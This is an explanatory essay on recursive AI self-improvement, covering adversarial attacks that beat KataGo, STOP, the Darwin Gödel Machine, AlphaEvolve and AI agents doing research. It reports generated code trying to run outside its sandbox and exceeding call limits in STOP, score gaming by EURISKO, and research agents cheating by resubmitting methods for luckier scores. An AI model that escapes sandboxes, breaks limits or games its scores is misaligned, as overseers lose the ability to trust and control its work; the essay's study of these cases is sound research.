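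*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked in AlphaZero for chess concepts that people did not already have. A mathematical comparison showed that AlphaZero's games contained features missing from human games. The researchers extracted concepts from the network and chose positions that illustrated them. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied these positions and became better at solving others based on the same concepts. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that people can learn and use at least some of what AlphaZero discovered.

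These studies are strong evidence against Yudkowsky's claim if it is read as requiring human-like thought. The programs found general concepts in a way quite unlike human study, then used them to improve further. One could still say the networks thought like people in some sense, since many of the concepts were human ones, but this would describe what good players know and no longer specify how a system has to learn it.

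### Encircled groups

The networks also have serious gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo had. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before the capture.

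The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player, and human amateurs could beat it.

People can use the same trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help. He could win even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several top Go programs this way. AlphaZero's own method has similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues cite a separate study in which an attacker won 65% of games against a private copy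 of AlphaZero that ran 800 simulations per move.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers had it play 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it could beat KataGo again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later fixes to KataGo and trained their own version through nine rounds of attack and defence. Newly trained attackers beat every version they tested with variations on the same attack.

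| Version of KataGo | Defence | Positions per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Examples of newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Built by Tseng and colleagues | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |

Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then loses a large group. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more, but they didn't give it a general understanding of rings. The variations look similar to a person, and even a novice can easily learn to defend against them.

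These failures suggest that KataGo can judge which groups are safe in a narrower range of positions than its results against people imply. Its judgments are right in nearly all the positions that come up in self-play, but wrong for a simple shape that rarely comes up there. Tseng and colleagues tested whether the type of network was to blame by training a professional-level program with a vision transformer, which is a very different type. The ring attack beat that program too. They suspect the cause is self-play itself, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose. A perfect evaluator doesn't solve this problem, since it can score only the games that the program plays.

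### How Yudkowsky and Hanson read the result

Yudkowsky responded in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He considered the program evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. Hanson had considered accumulated knowledge more important than architecture, but AlphaGo Zero played better than earlier versions without using centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson had also expected AI systems to need specialised parts from many companies, but a single laboratory had built AlphaGo Zero, with a simpler design than earlier versions.

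The speed also impressed Yudkowsky. Go programs had gone from being unable to challenge professionals to far surpassing them in about two years. He thought this showed that progress could look like "foom" without any self-improvement, and said he would have lost money betting against it. He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool that was superhuman at a particular task, like the many that computer science already had for jobs such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data. In his experience, most software problems needed complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the detail mattered more than having the right few tools. He doubted that one small system could outpace the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He thought the complexity of systems with very broad abilities, such as the human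 brain, would be better evidence, and he admitted that neither position was easy to disprove.

Robin Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that sudden innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind. AlphaGo Zero arguably contained two such innovations. When DeepMind compared network designs on the same set of games, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and combining move choice and position judgement in one network added about 600 more. Both changes support Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture, at least within one game.

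Yudkowsky is less convincing about accumulated knowledge. The rules of Go contain everything a program needs to work out which moves are good. Nobody can derive a drug's side effects from a short list of rules, so medicine needs records and experiments. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection, pointing out that people took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days, even though they had all the rules too. Learning faster from the same information is an advantage, but it cannot replace missing information.

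### What the games made easy

In Go, chess and shogi, a program can predict the exact position each move will produce. It can play millions of games, limited only by computing time. The rules determine the winner, and the program cannot change the result the way EURISKO's rule H59 changed its own score. Outside games, these conditions rarely all hold. Even in software, an incorrect program can pass a set of tests.

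Silver and Hassabis (2017), announcing AlphaGo Zero for DeepMind, hoped that similar techniques could help with other structured problems, such as protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. In those fields, a simulator or a laboratory has to replace the rules of the game. The search could exploit errors in a simulator, as EURISKO exploited loopholes in *Traveller*, and a laboratory could run far fewer than a trillion experiments.

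People also designed the learning algorithm, and neither program could change it. Researchers chose the search formula, the type of network, the training objective and the learning rate. They used an automatic method to tune AlphaGo Zero's search settings. For the 40-day run, they retuned those settings using the network from the three-day run. This was a second, slower loop run by people. As the network got better at Go, it gained no ability to design a better network or learning method.

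Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, starting from random weights, so the network learning shogi couldn't use anything another network had learned about chess. Only the learning algorithm carried over between games, and that was DeepMind's insight.

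## Language models that rewrite code, including their own tools

AlphaZero could not change its own learning algorithm, but since 2023 several research groups have returned to Lenat's idea of a program that rewrites programs, including parts of itself. Their systems get new code from a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text using vast amounts of human writing and code. Because of this training, the changes it proposes, unlike many of EURISKO's, usually make some sense for the program, even when they don't work.

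STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve are three systems that rewrite code without changing the weights of their language models. STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite a scaffold, the program around a language model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a working routine. AlphaEvolve mostly rewrites programs for other purposes. On the weakest reading of Yudkowsky's claim, the language model gives each system a large stock of insight that EURISKO did not have. Their results therefore help to show what recursion adds when some insight is already present.

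### STOP with strong and weak models

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. If *s* is the program, *u* the score, *L* the language model and *I* the improver, the new program is

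*s*′ = *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*).

An improver is also a program, so it can work on itself. Its own score, û, is the average score of the programs it produces on a set of tasks. Each round of STOP uses the current improver to write the next one:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(û, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*).

The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. The program receives ten-bit strings, each labeled according to whether certain hidden positions, the same for every string, contain an odd or even number of 1s. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. When the language model rewrote the improver, it received the improver's code and a general description of û but not the puzzle, so it could not raise the score by writing a solution to the puzzle into the improver.

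Across five runs with OpenAI's GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first three rounds, but it fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 had started with a higher score than GPT-4, 65% against 61%, mainly because GPT-4 tended to write elaborate programs that ran out of time.

GPT-3.5 often produced reasonable ideas, such as an algorithm that evolves programs by mutation, but its code was too simple or wrong. One of its improvers replaced random pieces of text in a program, with a small chance of a change on each line. This did little harm to the short programs that solved the puzzle but damaged the improver's longer code. AM's edits had failed on long definitions for much the same reason. Other improvers accidentally returned the program unchanged, and the process then stopped. Mixtral's scores fell more slowly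 because most of its changes were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

This is one of the cleanest tests of Yudkowsky's claim, because only the language model changed while the procedure stayed the same. Recursion helped the strong model and hurt the weak ones. But the test was small, and the weak models may not have failed for lack of insight. GPT-3.5 attempted a sensible search method but lacked the programming skill to write it correctly.

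Zelikman and colleagues took an improver from a GPT-4 run on the parity puzzle and tested it on five other tasks without changing it further.

| Task | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Parity without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two (maxcut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
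| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The improver had acquired a method that worked on more than one kind of problem. Most of the methods GPT-4 tried were standard, including beam search, which keeps several of the best candidates and extends each one, and simulated annealing, which accepts some worse candidates early in a search and fewer later. Its training data presumably covered both, but GPT-4 also used them in ways that were new to it. Its beam search resembled Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold published after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021.

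GPT-4 sometimes divided a program into functions and improved them one at a time. Suppose a program has five independent parts, and the model gets each part right half the time. It gets all five right in one attempt out of 32 on average, but if it can test the parts separately, it needs about two attempts at each. Lenat found the same advantage when he split EURISKO's rules into slots.

STOP also had EURISKO's problem with scores. In an early version of the parity task, some programs returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code calculated an accuracy of more than 1,000%. Improvers that exceeded the limits on model calls did better than those that stayed within them, so the loop selected them. Zelikman and colleagues also had each of two models write 10,000 versions of the improver and counted how many tried to run code outside a "sandbox", a restricted environment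 for testing. The rate was 0.42% for GPT-4 and 0.12% for GPT-3.5. Comments in the code typically gave efficiency as the reason, and a written warning did not reduce the rate.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP's improver was only a few dozen lines long and did one job. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a coding agent, a language model with a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. The system tests each change on a set of programming tasks, whereas Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine requires a proof.

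The starting agent is deliberately basic, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the agent failed and proposes one general improvement. The agent then writes the improvement into a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

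The system chooses parents at random, with a weight that depends on an agent's score α and on how many working children, *n*, it already has:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and about 0.05 if it solves 20%. But after the better agent has had nine children, its weight also falls to 0.05. The search therefore sometimes returns to weaker agents, in case their descendants do better. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

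Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (real problems from open-source Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). They also ran three simplified versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
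| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row tests recursion with a version in which the starting agent wrote every change, even after better agents entered the archive. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the complete system. Self-modification therefore accounts for about 11 points, a little over a third of the improvement.

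Comparing the complete run with the runs that lacked self-modification or the archive may overstate the benefit of those features, because the budgets were unequal. The complete run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, whereas the other runs cost about $10,000 each. However, the version without self-modification improved quickly and then tapered off, so a larger budget might not have helped it much. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, since Zhang and colleagues scored the strongest SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks, where a result of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

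The archive mattered more than self-modification. Without the archive, a bad change made all later ones harder, and the agent gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. In the complete system, 51.3% of new agents could edit code at all, compared with 32.5% without the archive and the same share without self-modification. These success rates are much higher than that of EURISKO, which always introduced bugs when it rewrote its control loop, but an agent that can edit code is not necessarily any better than its parent.

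The changes were sensible but not new to software engineers. The agents learned to view files by line number and to replace a particular piece of text instead of a whole file. They also learned to make several attempts at a task, to use the earlier attempts when writing the next one, and to have a language model choose the best. On SWE-bench, the best of these agents performed about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best commercial agents.

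Sunehag points out that an improvement can come from more computation, from a better model or from access to the results of earlier work. Making several attempts is partly a way of using more computation. If an agent solves 30% of tasks and its attempts are independent, three attempts with a perfect way to choose among them would solve 66%, without any better understanding of the tasks. By contrast, a more precise editing tool can save work on every later task, including later rewrites.

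Some evidence suggests that the gains were general. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. Transfer between benchmarks matters because o1 could see the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements, so the agents could have memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues looked through the changes and found no sign of this. The best agent probably overfitted somewhat to the 50 Polyglot tasks, though, because it scored 38.0% on them but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

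SWE-bench Verified is also less reliable than it seemed in 2025. Zhang and colleagues chose it because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, all of which models often failed. The Decoder described the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models' training data had included some of the problems. These faults make the absolute scores doubtful but matter less for comparing versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which all used the same model and the same tests.

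### Rewriting the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose parents or maintained its archive. It also relied on the assumption that agents better at coding tasks are better at improving themselves. That is plausible, since rewriting an agent is a coding task, but it can be wrong. Zelikman and colleagues had already noted that the improver that is best at improving other programs is not necessarily best at improving its own code.

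Later systems address both limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses a measure called clade-level metaproductivity. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 45% of tasks but its descendants do no better, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants reach 50%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A at first, whereas a measure based on descendants favours B. The descendant measure is closer to the multiplication factor *k*, because an improvement's score is based on the further improvements that follow from it.

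Gödel Agent, which the same survey covers, can alter its own code while running. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a 2026 system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications, which has led to gains in more than one field. Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself in the middle of a software task. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also lets the evaluator evolve along with the agents, in separate stages so that the scores remain stable enough to be useful.

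A rewritten procedure that helps in several fields probably contains something reusable, which supports the idea that these systems can acquire abstract knowledge about how to improve programs. But its usefulness across fields does not show that each round of improvement makes the next one easier, as Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement requires. Jiang Zhang and colleagues, who are not the group that built the Darwin Gödel Machine, distinguish two kinds of self-improvement in their work on introspection. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement increases the ability to improve. They classify virtually all current language-model systems as weak and conclude that no deployed system has convincingly achieved strong self-improvement.

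The Darwin Gödel Machine paper leaves open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. The run lasted only 80 rounds. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so a run of several thousand rounds would be very expensive. As with EURISKO, limited computing power could be mistaken for a lack of ideas.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that looks for better algorithms in mathematics and computing. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve then puts some earlier programs from a database into a prompt, along with their scores, and asks a language model for specific edits. It runs and scores the new program, then adds it to the database. In 2025 it used two versions of Google's Gemini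 model, a fast one to produce many candidates and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of samples from a small language model to evolve functions of up to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs thousands and can evolve programs of several hundred lines. AutoML-Zero, which had a different task and no language model, tried billions of candidate programs. A system that needs only thousands of candidates can test each one far more thoroughly. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing time testing a single program, which would be impossible with billions of programs.

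Better language models probably explain part of this improvement. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace parts of a system to see how much they matter, and found that AlphaEvolve did better as the underlying model improved. FunSearch, by contrast, had gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve also gives its models more context, including detailed results from earlier attempts, so the models alone don't account for the drop from millions of samples to thousands. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) called this drop remarkable and said it deserved a deeper explanation.

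AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the obvious way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It improved on the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes in all, though for 3 × 3 matrices it only matched the record of 23.

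AlphaEvolve found these multiplication methods by improving a standard program that searches for them. It made 15 successive changes to the program, including new ways to add randomness and to push the numbers towards whole or half values. For many other problems, each new search program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer that earlier programs had found. Early programs were good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones were good at fine adjustments. Lenat had wanted EURISKO to build on its own heuristics in this way, but AlphaEvolve's heuristics were specialised for one problem, or even one stage of it, and did not change AlphaEvolve itself.

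Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. One of the improvements was on the kissing problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

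Davis doubted that all these results were important. He pointed out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so for matrices of ordinary numbers the 48-step method could need from 50 to 144 multiplications. On the kissing problem, he contrasted AlphaEvolve's answer with the papers that had reached 592. One was a 26-page study of geometric symmetries that gave the result in a single paragraph. He thought that approach was more interesting and more likely to lead to further results, though he stressed that he was not an expert. The study of symmetries may have produced an insight by Yudkowsky's definition, whereas AlphaEvolve may have found only a better answer.

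A small improvement can be valuable if people use it often enough. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that a scheduling rule from the system recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips and made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%. These are all Google's own figures.

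The last of them completes a loop, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, but the loop is weak. A 23% increase in speed cuts an operation's running time by about 19%. If that saved 1% of total training time, the operation took up about 5% of the total, so even an instant version could save no more than that. If returns are proportional, as in the example of the self-optimising compiler, a 1% gain adds only another 0.01 percentage points. AlphaEvolve could have a greater effect by saving engineers' time, since Google DeepMind says it reduced this kind of optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

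AlphaEvolve's loop was not hard to reproduce. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. The system also outperformed two other open-source systems on 6 of 9 problems with the same budget, so the details of the search make some difference.

### Language models that check their own work

STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve all used an outside test to check each change. In Self-Refine, a simpler loop with no such test, a language model writes an answer, then repeatedly criticises and revises it. Jiang Zhang and colleagues report in their review that the gains stop after a few rounds. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who found that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and often made correct answers worse.

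Chen and colleagues describe a study of self-refinement in literary translation that tested nine language models on seven language pairs. Revision improved the translations' fluency, style and terminology, but improved their faithfulness to the original less consistently. The models mostly moved each draft towards the way they would normally write instead of fixing its errors, so a second round has little left to change.

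A model can, however, usefully check its own work against explicit rules, such as a word limit. Chen and colleagues report that by 2026 almost all new systems for refining answers used some outside check, for example running a database query to see whether it works. They describe this as a retreat from autonomy that made the systems more reliable.

Training a model on its own output over several generations can also cause model collapse, in which the text becomes less varied and rare patterns disappear. A better scaffold does not prevent this, because the problem is in the training data.

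Self-refinement is a difficult case for the view that a lack of insight is the bottleneck. These models have a great deal of widely applicable knowledge and the loop is closed, yet it stalls almost at once. When researchers add a trustworthy check, the same models can keep improving their answers for much longer, which suggests the evaluator was the main constraint. Yudkowsky could reply that noticing one's own mistakes also takes insight, and that a model with more of it would need less outside help. Jiang Zhang and colleagues similarly propose that lasting self-improvement requires introspection, the ability to simulate one's own operation and predict the effect of a change, and they find no evidence that current language models fully have it. EURISKO lacked the same ability when it rewrote H12. However, the argument for introspection depends on an analogy with self-reproducing machines,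 and nobody has shown that a system with better introspection would avoid the stall.

### How much came from the loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine offers a way to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. Its SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its builders also tried the starting agent and the best agent from that run with two other models.

| Language model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
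|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The newer Claude model was no better than the older one with the starting scaffold, but it was 9.5 points better with the evolved scaffold. The weakest result with the evolved scaffold was barely half the strongest. The benefit of a better model depended on the scaffold, and the benefit of a better scaffold depended on the model, so it makes little sense to give each a fixed share of the credit.

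The Polyglot run, in which o3-mini had done the test tasks, was less encouraging. Its evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Such small gains hardly support the builders' conclusion that the improvements carry over to other models. The scaffold may have mostly made up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini. Both Claude models did better with the starting scaffold than o3-mini did after 80 rounds of improvement.

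Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same code for training an AI model. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. This improvement came with new models, without one model repeatedly improving itself. However, Anthropic made the measurement itself, on a single task, and a 52-fold speed-up of this code does not mean that it can train its products 52 times faster.

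Earlier models may have helped build the later ones. If so, the increase comes partly from a much larger loop that also includes Anthropic's researchers, data and computers. The training-code task cannot settle this because it measures progress against a fixed target and so does not test Sunehag's criterion.

The evaluator's contribution is the hardest to measure, because none of these systems can run without one. STOP needed a score for every task, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used benchmarks that other people had spent years assembling. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve, notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works best where the check is strongest, as with a formal proof, and worst where a model has only its own opinion. Choosing what is worth evaluating takes research taste,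 which no check can supply and which becomes more important when AI agents do open-ended research.

Writing an evaluator can take a lot of insight. Google DeepMind says it set up most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months on this setup. They learned from early results which constraints they had forgotten to state and which ways of scoring led to valid solutions, then changed the task accordingly. Novikov and colleagues also report that for some matrix sizes they got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

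These accounts may differ because a mathematical problem with a simple score is much easier to set up than a messy scientific one. Davis asked Google DeepMind to publish how many hours people spent, how many attempts they made with different settings and how much computing time they used, both for problems AlphaEvolve solved and for those where it failed. Those figures would help show how often the search found a good answer by itself and how often people had to adjust the problem until it did.

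## AI agents as AI researchers

People choose the problem AlphaEvolve works on and write the scoring function it uses. A researcher has to come up with both. Research usually involves choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, building an experiment, running it and judging the result, and most projects repeat these steps many times. By autumn 2026, AI agents could do most of the building and running of experiments. They also supplied many of the hypotheses, mostly by adapting published methods. But people still chose nearly all the questions, and agents were poor at judging when to abandon an approach unless people had given them a reliable score.

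This is roughly the pattern to expect if research taste is the bottleneck, since taste matters most in choosing questions and deciding which results deserve more work. But agents could also fail at these steps because they haven't been trained to do them, or because they lose track of a long project.

### Two unpublished research questions

In most tests of AI agents as researchers, the agent has to improve a given metric, such as a model's accuracy. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance depends partly on luck. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. The results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones that get in.

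In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper or being able to look up the answer. One of the paper's authors, who had already spent months on the question, then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

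One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a change in the data given to a certain type of model makes its predictions unreliable. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS in six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for computing hardware.

Both graders rejected the papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first got a 2 and the second a 1.

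The agents managed the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but left the experiments to the agents. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

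The first hypotheses were reasonable too, and both graders found them similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets, often artificial or hand-picked, and dropped them when the results were poor. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and tried no others, although it had more than 100 hours left. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. David Africa, who graded the other paper, said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

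The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a separate agent that saw only the finished paper. In 15 rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake: it spent nearly all the money in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had too little left to test its best one properly. It found a real dataset to work with, whereas the Claude agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to data, but it made no new contribution either.

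The study has clear weaknesses. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, as they acknowledge. The agents had to hand in a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. The original authors took months, and nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days. The grades were so low that bias alone probably doesn't explain them. But the study doesn't show how much of the gap between the agents and the original authors came from judgement and how much from time.

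### Ten problems with ready-made scores

The same model did far better when people supplied a way to judge the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and vulnerability to prompts designed to bypass safety training.

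Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, each by the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

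A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has made half of the possible improvement. The program combined the shares from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. A method that made half of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 33%. The program also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

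The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents scored about 150 methods per fault. If 150 equally good methods had random errors in their scores, the top score would probably be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison. The result is good evidence that many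 attempts with quick feedback beat a few careful guesses, but not that agents guess better than researchers.

Another part of the study comes closer to testing research taste, because it compares runs with and without human steering. The agents started from one of the researchers' ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. Both sets used the same model, benchmarks and faults, and their results were the same within the margin of error. Where the evaluator was good, the agents apparently did not need an experienced person to tell them where to start.

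The agents did need published research. When Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement instead of 29.4%. The size of the difference is uncertain because this was a single run. The agents' methods also drew heavily on earlier papers. For example, 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on work from 2023.

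An AI judge rated the human ideas as no more original than the agents'. The agents' winning methods received novelty scores of 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When the researchers allowed only methods that the judge rated as novel, the winners' scores rose to 64 and 66. In a separate audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Agents can evidently produce unusual ideas on request, but they can't reliably tell which ones will work.

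The two studies used the same language model but gave it different parts of the research process:

| Step | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People |
| Forming a hypothesis | Agents; sensible at first | Agents; mostly variations on published methods |
| Building and running | Agents | Agents |
| Judging during the project | Agents and AI reviewers | Benchmarks that people chose |
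| Result | Both papers rejected | All ten faults reduced |

The difference in judging probably explains much of the difference in results, though the problems also differed in other ways. Half an hour of training was enough to test an idea about sycophancy, but an idea about personas needed a well-designed experiment to produce a meaningful result.

The agents sometimes cheated even when they had good scores. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the cheating attempts became the reported method for a fault. EURISKO's rule H59 had also gamed its score.

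An earlier project at Anthropic had a similar division of labour. Staff chose the problem, which was how to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one, and wrote the scoring method. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, two researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week, while a group of agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to larger models.

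Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues also tried an experiment closer to recursive self-improvement, in which a weaker model helped train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its safety training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agents could not change the training method, and they had optimised the model for the same audit. The experiment improved the model's behaviour, not its ability to do research, so it does not show that the next round would be easier.

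### Direct tests of research taste

Anthropic has tested how well models choose the next step in an investigation, which is one part of research taste. Its researchers found 129 moments in their own work with Claude when a person had taken an unproductive detour. They showed various models only the work before each detour and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the person had suggested the better step.

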